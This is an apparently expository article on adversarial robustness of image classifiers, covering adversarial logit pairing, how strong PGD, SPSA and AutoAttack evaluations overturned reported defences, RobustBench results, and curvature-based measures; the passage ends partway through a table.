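A clean image belongs to its own epsilon-ball, so its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss in the ball. If the worst-case loss is small, the clean loss is too, and the extra term is redundant. The term makes a difference when the network can't reduce both. In the worked example, the losses were 0.07 and 1.35, which sum to about 1.42. A second network might have losses of 0.70 and 0.80 on the same two images, giving the adversarial image probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. This network labels the adversarial image correctly and has the lower worst-case loss, but its losses sum to 1.50. Mixed training would therefore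 favour the first network, which gets the adversarial image wrong. A pairing penalty could reverse that choice, because the second network's outputs on the two images are more alike.

Engstrom and colleagues wrote the ALP objective with only two terms, the clean loss and the pairing penalty. The adversarial image then has no cross-entropy loss of its own, so it gets the correct label only if its logits follow those of the clean image. Mosbach and colleagues noted that the attacked model was trained this way, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with mixed training. Kannan and colleagues also told Engstrom's team that the published scores came from other, unreleased models. The objection to the clean loss applies to both forms of ALP.

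Xie and Yuille tested how including clean images in adversarial training affects robustness on ImageNet, using epsilon 16/255 and a targeted attack of 2,000 steps. Accuracy under attack was 20.9% with mixed training, 23.0% with ALP, and 39.2% with training on adversarial images alone. Removing the clean images therefore raised accuracy about nine times as much as adding the pairing penalty did.

Xie and Yuille traced most of this drop in accuracy to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance across a batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so statistics from a mixed batch fit neither group well. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same mismatch in a different network. When Xie and Yuille kept separate statistics for the two groups and used the adversarial statistics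 for testing, accuracy under attack rose to 38.3% for mixed training and 35.3% for ALP, so the pairing penalty now lowered accuracy by three points. When they replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately, mixed training reached 39.0% under attack and 67.5% on clean images, compared with 62.3% on clean images for purely adversarial training.

Minimising clean loss is therefore not harmful in itself. Xie and Yuille found no such weakness at epsilon 8/255, and Mosbach and colleagues got consistent results on small images. Under their strongest PGD attacks, mixed training scored 88.2% on MNIST and purely adversarial training scored 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, at the large epsilon of 16/255, the scores were 7.3% and 6.7%. Neither difference is meaningful with 1,000 test images.

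### The cost of training on targeted examples

The inner problem of the min-max objective is to maximize the loss for the true class. For ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues instead generated training examples with targeted attacks, which can miss the wrong class that the network is most easily led to predict. In the worked example, an untargeted attack produced the logits (2, 3, 0). Suppose an attack aimed at the third class reaches only (3, 1, 2). The network still predicts the correct class and the loss is 0.41 instead of 1.35, so training on this example does little to fix the weakness towards the second class.

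Targeted attacks had become common on ImageNet for reasons largely unrelated to solving the min-max problem. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) targeted the least likely class to produce more interesting errors than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks to avoid what they called label leaking. When they trained with a single-step attack that used the true label, the network learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the perturbation, and its accuracy on adversarial images rose above its accuracy on clean ones. They also found that label leaking disappeared with multi-step attacks, so it is no reason to avoid the true label when training with PGD.

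Kannan and colleagues cited a recommendation by Anish Athalye and colleagues to report targeted attacks on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues, whose team included Athalye, replied that this advice applied to evaluating attacks, not to training a defence or showing that it is secure.

Mosbach and colleagues compared training on untargeted examples with training on examples aimed at the least likely class. They used Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the data set, and tested with PGD aimed at random classes, using 400 steps and 100 restarts. With mixed training, untargeted examples gave 17.9% accuracy and targeted ones gave 9.4%. Adding ALP raised these figures to 20.1% and 13.5%. Both comparisons support Engstrom and colleagues. With purely adversarial training, targeted examples gave the higher accuracy, 16.3% compared with 12.5%. However, the network trained only on untargeted examples classified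 just 19.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 41.2% for the one trained only on targeted examples. The untargeted attack was probably too strong for the network facing it to learn the task, as PGD had been for the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues.

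## Testing robustness around the test images

Kannan and colleagues reported that a network trained with ALP classified 27.9% of ImageNet images correctly under attack. Other researchers can test this figure by attacking the network again, on the same kind of images and within the same epsilon-balls, and checking whether accuracy falls.

Further attacks can lower the score but never raise it, because an image counts as robust only if it survives every run of every attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. One attack breaks 300 of them, and another breaks 280, including 200 that the first also breaks. The first attack alone would give a score of 60%, and the second alone 62%. Together they break 380 images, so the score is 52%. The true robust accuracy may be lower still, because someone may yet discover a stronger attack (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving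 adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and occasionally a proof gives a lower bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attacks, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 32.64% under attack and a proved accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. However, the network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Mosbach and colleagues explain that provable bounds are usually too low to be useful unless the training was designed to raise them, and in 2018 the proof methods did not scale to ImageNet. Evaluators of ALP therefore had to rely on attacks, whose results depend heavily on the settings.

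### Steps, step sizes and restarts

PGD needs enough steps to find a damaging point in the ball. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, with epsilon 16/255. An attack that starts near the original image uses eight of those steps to reach the edge of the ball, leaving two to correct its direction. A more careful evaluator would add steps until the loss stops rising.

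The best step size varies from network to network, so Mosbach and colleagues searched over combinations of step size and number of steps. The usual attack on MNIST takes 40 steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3. They found that 200 steps of about 0.2 worked much better. A step of that size moves a pixel two-thirds of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge, which probably helps the attack escape small peaks in the loss. From a single random start, the new settings lowered the accuracy of a network trained with logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%. They lowered the accuracy of a network trained only on adversarial images from 95.2% to 92.7%.

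Restarts matter most when few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If one run succeeds on an image with probability p, the chance that r independent runs all fail is

(1 − p)^r.

If a single run has probability p = 0.001 of finding an adversarial example, 100 runs find one only about 10% of the time, while 10,000 runs almost always do. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of 10,000 PGD runs on individual MNIST images, using a network trained with CLP. On some images, only runs with a lucky starting point reached a high loss. Their plots mark a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.30. Above this loss, the network gives the true class a probability below 0.1, so one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability and the image is misclassified.

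A search with 10,000 restarts of 200 steps each requires 2 million gradient computations per image, 50,000 times as many as the usual 40-step attack.

### The attacker's loss and target

PGD usually searches for a point with high cross-entropy loss, but a higher loss does not always bring the attacker closer to a wrong label. Suppose the model assigns the true class and two wrong classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at one point in the ball, and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 at another. The first point has the higher loss, 0.92 compared with 0.80, but only the second is misclassified. An attack that lowers the logit margin directly would choose the second point.

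Cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the logits. If we multiply the logits (4, 1, 0) by 100, the label stays the same, but the larger of the two wrong-class probabilities drops to about 10⁻¹³⁰. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds that to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stays where it is. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss avoids this problem. For a correctly classified image, it equals

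−(logit margin) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

Here it is −3/4 both before and after the multiplication, so a change in scale cannot hide the slope from the attacker.

The choice of target class can change which defence looks better. When Mosbach and colleagues aimed their strongest attack on Tiny ImageNet at random wrong classes, a network trained only on adversarial images kept 16.3% accuracy, and adding ALP made little difference (16.5%). When the attacks aimed at the least likely class, adding ALP lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 19.7%. Trying every wrong class as the target would remove this dependence, but the computation required grows with the number of classes.

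### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients don't lead attacks to them. Multiplying the logits by 100 is an artificial way to cause it. A loss surface with many small peaks can also cause it, because PGD gets stuck on them.

One check is to attack without gradients. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at random nearby points. It uses less information than PGD, so it should not do much better. Mosbach and colleagues ran it on MNIST for 200 steps with 8,192 samples per step and one start. The table below compares it with the usual PGD attack and with their strongest attack.

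| Training on MNIST | Usual PGD | SPSA | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 44.8% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial images only | 95.2% | 92.9% | 88.0% |

SPSA lowered accuracy by over 16 points more than the usual PGD attack did on CLP and logit squeezing, but by only 2.3 points more on the adversarially trained network. This contrast is a clear sign of gradient masking. For CLP and logit squeezing, however, accuracy was still about ten times as high under SPSA as under the strongest PGD attack. A gradient-free attack from a single start can therefore reveal a problem, but if it fails, that is weak evidence of robustness.

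### The attack on the released ImageNet network

Engstrom and colleagues tested an ALP-trained residual network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They first used the evaluation program from the same release. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced the network's accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until the attack converged or reached 1,000 steps.

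At epsilon 16/255, with a random target class for each image, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly. The attack produced the target class for 98.6% of the images, and the network put the other 0.8% or so in other wrong classes. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues also attacked a network with standard training. Both this network and the ALP network had roughly 0% accuracy at this epsilon, but PGD needed more steps to succeed against the ALP network. ALP had made adversarial examples slower to find without removing them, so accuracy under an attack with few steps was misleadingly high.

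Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the attack does not directly disprove that figure. The figure is still poor evidence of robustness, because it was measured with attacks of at most 10 steps, and the released network's accuracy collapsed under longer attacks.

The comparison table of Engstrom and colleagues wrongly lists the defence of Mądry and colleagues at 1.5% accuracy on ImageNet. In the original table of Kannan and colleagues, that figure belongs to the earlier method of Kurakin and colleagues, while the version of Mądry's method that Kannan and colleagues trained on mixed batches scored 3.9%. The error may come from the abstract of Kannan and colleagues, which gives ALP's improvement as from 1.5% to 27.9%. The error does not affect the 0.6% result.

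### Stronger attacks on three data sets

Mosbach and colleagues examined more of the proposed methods. Nobody had released networks trained with CLP or logit squeezing, so they trained their own, adding Gaussian noise to the images as Kannan and colleagues had done. They also trained networks with and without ALP, and tested each network on 1,000 randomly chosen images.

The attacks on MNIST were untargeted, with epsilon 0.3. "ALP alone" in the table means the clean loss plus the pairing penalty, without further adversarial training.

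| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 1 start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP alone | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Mixed | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Mixed + ALP | 98.3% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial only | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
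| Adversarial only + ALP | 98.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The CLP and squeezing networks had almost no robustness to the strongest attack. ALP did not collapse, but it added little to adversarial training. ALP alone ended 0.7 points above mixed training and 0.9 points above purely adversarial training. The accompanying text gives ALP's advantage as 1.7 points, but that is the gain from adding ALP to mixed training.

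Adding ALP to purely adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.4 points under the usual attack but lowered it by 2.3 points after 10,000 restarts. Each score after 10,000 restarts has a sampling error of about 1 point, so it is unclear whether ALP helps or harms on MNIST. Still, the reversal shows that testing with a weak attack can put two defences in the wrong order.

The CIFAR-10 tests used untargeted attacks with epsilon 16/255, twice the usual limit, which partly explains the low scores.

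| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 10 steps of 2/255, 1 start | 400 steps of 4/255, 1 start | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP alone | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Mixed | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Mixed + ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial only | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
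| Adversarial only + ALP | 65.7% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing had the highest score under the short attack but nearly the lowest under the strongest one. ALP alone scored highest under the strongest attack, 3.4 points above mixed training, but its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. The sampling error of each score is about 1 point or less, so the gain is probably not due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless left open whether ALP actually adds robustness or only makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

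The attacks on Tiny ImageNet used random target classes and epsilon 16/255. CLP's accuracy fell from 12.2% under a single 10-step run to 0.7% under 100 runs of 400 steps, and logit squeezing's fell from 12.8% to 0.8%. An ordinarily trained network kept 0.4% under the same strong attack, so neither method helped much. The released ALP network for this data set, which Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned from an ImageNet model, dropped from 31.8% to 3.6%.

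Adding ALP to purely adversarial training gained 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000, while clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points, to 37.0%.

### Why the two studies differ on ALP

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that ALP was not robust, while Mosbach and colleagues found that it might add some robustness. The results are compatible because the two groups tested different networks. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a single ImageNet network trained without cross-entropy loss on adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues tested several training mixtures on three smaller data sets.

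The networks trained with ALP alone are the closest match to the one in the first study. Under the strongest attacks, their accuracy was 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it was between 0.3% and 1.4%, depending on how Mosbach and colleagues chose the targets during training, which is in line with the first study's 0.6% on ImageNet. The pairing penalty can evidently replace direct training on adversarial images for digit recognition, but not for telling apart hundreds of kinds of photograph. The experiments on each data set also used different network architectures and attack settings, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

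The training mixture also affects robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, networks trained with a cross-entropy loss on adversarial images kept 9% to 20% accuracy under the strongest random-target attacks, with or without ALP. We can therefore infer little from the released ImageNet network about networks that combine ALP with full adversarial training. But neither study found an improvement over mixed training close to the sevenfold one that Kannan and colleagues had reported.

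### AutoAttack

A search over attack settings for every network takes a lot of work, and a researcher who wants a defence to succeed may stop too early. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, fixes the procedure in advance. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it runs.
- APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss does the same with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, and aims at several wrong classes in turn.
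- The fast adaptive boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack needs no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to a wrong label.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack was still the usual standard in mid-2026, when *VanillaBench* (2026) described it as widely accepted, strong and free of parameters to tune.

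Researchers still sometimes shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the attacks and a fixed quarter of the test images to save computation. Its scores were about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard, so small differences between papers may come from the testing rather than the defences.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also shows how much the choice of attack still matters. It tested a large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an earlier add-on defence called FTA2C. The network's accuracy ranged from 48.10% to 60.44%, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the range was 22.07% to 30.71%.

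### Where AutoAttack overestimates robustness

RobustBench ranks networks by their AutoAttack accuracy and also records the best known accuracy, which is lower if another attack has done better. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the two figures differ by at most 0.13 points for single adversarially trained networks without unusual components. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports that MALT, a 2024 attack, lowered the leading network's score only from 42.67% to 42.66%. AutoAttack therefore seems to be nearly as strong as the best current attacks against ordinary adversarially trained networks.

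AutoAttack is much less reliable when a defence adds a component that interferes with gradients. One defence on the RobustBench list inserts a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation, into an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried adversarial examples generated against the original network. The original network scored 66.56%, so the block had apparently made the classifier less robust even though it raised the AutoAttack score.

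MeanSparse, a more recent example, removes small variations around the mean from a trained network's internal values. Where it flattens these values, the network has no useful gradient, so evaluators used the MeanSparse operator to compute outputs and a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 results and one CIFAR-100 result for this method.

| Original network | Original accuracy under attack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
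|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to improve all three networks under AutoAttack, but under the adapted attack, each network with MeanSparse is less accurate than the original. An evaluator who sees a gain from an added component should therefore attack a version that lets gradients pass through the component, and also try adversarial examples generated on the network without it.

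Several groups are trying to automate the search for such problems. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether an attack has converged. The tool flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 64% to 100%. It also computes a quick robustness score, which ranked about 91% of the pairs among ten leading CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as AutoAttack. It can help evaluators decide what to test first, but the evidence is too limited for it to replace AutoAttack.

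### The best robust accuracies in 2026

A large network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) has the highest known accuracy under attack on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 73.71% at ℓ∞ epsilon 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. The lack of newer models may mean that progress has slowed, or only that researchers have submitted fewer networks.

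The leading network labels 93.68% of clean images correctly, so its classification risk is 6.32%. For another 19.97% of the images, the network classifies the clean image correctly, but known attacks find an adversarial example within a distance of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy under attack is 42.66%, and the accuracy on clean images is 75.22%.

For comparison, the RobustBench entry for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training has an accuracy of 44.04%, about two points below the 46% that they reported in 2017. Adversarial training is well regarded largely because years of stronger attacks have lowered this figure so little. Four other defences, from 2019 and 2020, have clean accuracies of about 89% to 94% but score between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

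Much of the later improvement has come with larger networks and more training data. The ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all either trained on 20 million to 300 million synthetic images or build on a network that did, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. The extra images give adversarial training many more epsilon-balls in which to find mistakes, but the leaderboard doesn't separate this effect from that of network size. Despite the improvement, Salvatore and colleagues judge that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision.

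### Later tests of logit pairing

The RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard doesn't include ALP, CLP or logit squeezing. The most similar method listed is TRADES, which penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for a clean image and its altered version. TRADES scores 53.08%, nine points more than the entry for Mądry and colleagues, at a marginally smaller epsilon. That result doesn't apply to ALP, because ALP's penalty compares logits and its training objective is different.

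Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), contains a more direct comparison in a chapter first published in 2021. He trained networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at epsilon 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
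| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% | 288 seconds |
| ALP | 75.9% | 48.8% | 341 seconds |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 422 seconds |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, ALP gained 0.7 points under attack and lost 7.9 points on clean images. Even with all 10,000 test images, a gain of that size could easily be due to chance. On MNIST, ALP scored 92.5% against a 10-step attack, slightly below the 93.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

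Robey also lists a method called CLP, with 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. This is probably not the original CLP, which trains only on clean images. Each pass of training with Robey's version took 341 seconds, as long as with ALP, compared with 28 seconds for ordinary training. The score therefore doesn't contradict CLP's collapse under the attacks by Mosbach and colleagues.

The comparison used neither AutoAttack nor many restarts, so all of its scores may be too high and ALP's small lead could disappear. On MNIST, ALP's lead of 1.4 points had already become a deficit of 2.3 with 10,000 restarts.

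## Measuring whether the loss surface is smooth

Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether ALP made networks more robust or only made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. Attack scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the attack fails in both. Researchers therefore also measure the shape of the loss surface. On a smooth surface, the gradient at one point predicts the loss a short distance away, so a failed gradient-based attack is better evidence that the ball contains no adversarial example.

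### The input surface and the weight surface

The loss depends on both the input and the weights, so it has two surfaces. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, moving over the input loss surface, which has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. Training keeps the data fixed and changes the weights, moving over the weight loss surface, which often has millions of dimensions. Researchers call both surfaces "the loss landscape", so it is easy to apply a finding about one to the other by mistake.

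A linear classifier shows how different the two can be. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study one with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and a score w·x. If an attacker can change each input value by up to c, the best attack moves every value by c in the harmful direction. This lowers the score of the true class by c‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

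ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁)).

This classifier's score is linear in the input, so its input surface is very smooth and a single gradient step finds the worst point in the ball. Its weight surface is not smooth, because the worst-case loss has a kink wherever a weight equals zero. With c = 0.1, for example, the slope of c|w| jumps from −0.1 to 0.1 as w passes through zero.

### Plotting a slice of the input surface

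The simplest way to inspect the input surface is to plot a slice of it. The researcher picks an image x and two directions r₁ and r₂, then computes the loss at x + a·r₁ + b·r₂ for a grid of values a and b. The result is a three-dimensional plot with the loss as height.

Studies differ in the directions they choose. Engstrom and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, which is the direction used by the fast gradient sign method, and a random vector of ones and minus ones. Their plots for the released ImageNet network suggest that ALP sometimes makes the surface "bumpier" and lowers the loss in a small region around the image. This fits their attack's slow progress on that network.

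Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss surface along two random directions around the first eight test images of each data set. The CLP network's surface had many local maxima around the MNIST images. The logit squeezing network's surface had local maxima around some of the CIFAR-10 images. Both findings are consistent with the attacks needing many restarts to break these networks.

The plots for ALP are harder to interpret. When Mosbach and colleagues trained with only the clean loss and the pairing penalty, the MNIST surface had a local maximum at the image itself. That looks like gradient masking, but the network kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the surface of the corresponding network looked easy to climb, and restarts lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point. An odd-looking plot is therefore a reason to try stronger attacks, but it does not prove that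 the network is vulnerable.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, compared rough and smooth surfaces more systematically. They plotted the loss surfaces of six defences on a CIFAR-10 image, along the sign of the gradient and a direction at right angles to the gradient. Four of the defences add random noise inside the network. Another, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU with a discontinuous function, and the last adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss discontinuous. All six surfaces were rough. They also plotted the nine CIFAR-10 defences that then scored highest on RobustBench, where adversarial training dominated, and those surfaces were smooth.

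To find out whether the roughness was hiding adversarial examples, Eustratiadis and colleagues changed how PGD computes its direction. At each step, the attack adds Gaussian noise to the current image m times and averages the gradients:

ω = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(x + η_i), where each η_i is random noise.

Small bumps push the individual gradients in different directions, so their effects largely cancel out in the average, leaving the overall slope. With m = 16, a 10-step attack lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all on CIFAR-10 from 58.0% to 33.1%, while lengthening the ordinary attack to 100 steps lowered it only to 48.2%. Averaging also strengthened a gradient-free attack, which reduced the same defence's accuracy to 64.5% instead of 70.2%. Bumps evidently weaken gradient-free attacks too, which helps explain why Mosbach and colleagues could detect gradient masking with SPSA but could not break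 CLP with it.

A plot shows only two directions out of thousands. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any particular direction is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.02, so the two are almost at right angles. A plot along two random directions could look flat even if a short step in some third direction changed the label. Using the gradient as one of the directions makes the plot more relevant to attacks, but the gradient is unreliable on a rough surface. Plots also cover only a few images and give no number for comparing networks.

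### Curvature of the input surface

Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. For a function of many variables, the Hessian matrix describes the curvature. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to pixels i and j. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If an eigenvalue is 10, the slope along its direction grows by 10 for each unit of distance. If all the eigenvalues are zero, the surface is locally a plane, possibly tilted.

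The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, avoided computing them all by comparing gradients at two points. For a direction z and a small distance h, the product of the Hessian H and z is approximately

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h,

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the input. If the slope along z is 1 at the image and 3 at a distance of 0.1, for example, the measured curvature is (3 − 1)/0.1 = 20.

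The distance h should not be too small. The logits of a ReLU network are linear in the input within each of many small regions, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The slope changes at the borders between regions, and a comparison over a finite distance includes those changes. This makes the measurement more relevant to an attacker, who moves a finite distance, but its value depends on h.

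Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this method to measure how adversarial training changes curvature. They fine-tuned normally trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or 10 passes through SVHN. Fine-tuning existing networks let them attribute the change to the adversarial examples rather than to other differences between two training runs. They then computed all the eigenvalues at 100 random test images and averaged them. A few eigenvalues were large before fine-tuning, and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller on both data sets. It also flattened cross-sections of the decision boundary and moved the boundary further from the image.

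### How curvature limits the smallest successful attack

The same study gives a mathematical reason to expect low curvature to help. Consider a two-class problem and an image x that the network classifies correctly. The label changes when the loss reaches ln 2, and the loss gap c is the amount by which the loss must rise to get there. Let g be the gradient at x and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If a quadratic function describes the loss well near x, a change of ℓ2 length r can raise the loss by at most

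‖g‖·r + ½·ν·r².

An attack succeeds only if this rise is at least c. Solving for r gives a lower bound on the length r* of the smallest change that fools the network:

r* ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

An attacker can also move along the direction u in which the surface curves most. The distance needed along u is an upper bound on r*. Its formula is the same except that |g·u|, the slope along u, replaces ‖g‖. The table uses a gradient of length 1, a loss gap of 1 and a slope along u of 0.5.

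| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound on r* | Upper bound on r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

With no curvature, the lower bound would be c/‖g‖ = 1. Raising the curvature to 100 lets an attack succeed with a change about one-seventh as long, even though the slope at the image stays the same.

The bounds coincide if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The bounds should therefore be fairly tight for the fine-tuned network, as far as the quadratic approximation holds.

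This result seems to conflict with an older explanation by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. The formula shows how both can be partly right. If the loss surface is perfectly linear with a gradient of length 10, changing the image by only 0.1 is enough to close a loss gap of 1. Robustness requires a gentle slope at the image and low curvature around it, so that the slope stays gentle.

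The bound applies only to the quadratic approximation. A network could have low curvature at x but a sudden rise in the loss halfway to the edge of the ball, and the formula would not account for it. Small gradients and low curvature can also come from very large logits, which flatten the loss without removing any adversarial example.

### Training for low curvature

Adversarial training lowers curvature, but the lower curvature could be a side effect of something else that makes networks robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore lowered the curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

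γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The direction z is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the curvature in every direction would be too slow, so CURE uses a direction in which the curvature is expected to be high. The researchers applied CURE to ordinary networks for 20 passes through the data and tested them on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at epsilon 8/255.

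| Training | ResNet-18, under attack | WideResNet-28×10, under attack | ResNet-18, clean | WideResNet-28×10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 45.8% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

The ResNet-18 trained with CURE had about five-sixths of the accuracy under attack that it had with adversarial training. During training, the curvature fell as accuracy under attack rose, and the final eigenvalues were very similar to those after adversarial fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because CURE changed the training to lower curvature and the network became more robust. Low curvature is probably a large part of how adversarial training works.

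The remaining gap was 7.4 points for ResNet-18 and 4.4 points for the wider network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that adversarial training may have effects that a second-order approximation misses, or that their settings for γ and h were not the best. On SVHN, CURE reached 28.4% at epsilon 12/255, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

A penalty on gradients could also cause gradient masking, so they attacked the wider network with more steps of PGD, and with SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients. Accuracy was 41.1% after 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% under SPSA, and neither result suggests masking. AutoAttack did not yet exist, so CURE's scores may still be somewhat too high.

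### The local Lipschitz constant

Slope and curvature describe the loss, which involves the true label and the softmax function. Another approach measures how much the class scores themselves change. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues defined the empirical Lipschitz constant of a classifier f over n images as

(1/n) · Σ max ‖f(x_i) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x_i − x′‖∞, with x′ anywhere in the ball around x_i.

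For each image, the fraction is the total change in the scores divided by the largest change in any pixel. A search similar to PGD looks for the point that maximizes this fraction.

A small constant can guarantee local robustness if the logit margin is large enough. The margin cannot change by more than the total change in the scores. If the true constant at an image is 26 and epsilon is 0.031, the total change is at most 26 × 0.031 = 0.8, so the image keeps its label if its margin is above 0.8. With a constant of 426, the margin would have to exceed 13.

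Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES and three other methods. Gradient regularization penalises the size of the input gradient, local linearity regularization (LLR) penalises departures from a linear loss, and robust self-training here uses a weighted mix of clean and adversarial losses. The CIFAR-10 results below come from 10 steps of PGD at epsilon 0.031, and the last two columns give training accuracy minus test accuracy. The table shows the strongest settings of robust self-training and TRADES.

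| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Lipschitz constant | Gap, clean | Gap, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
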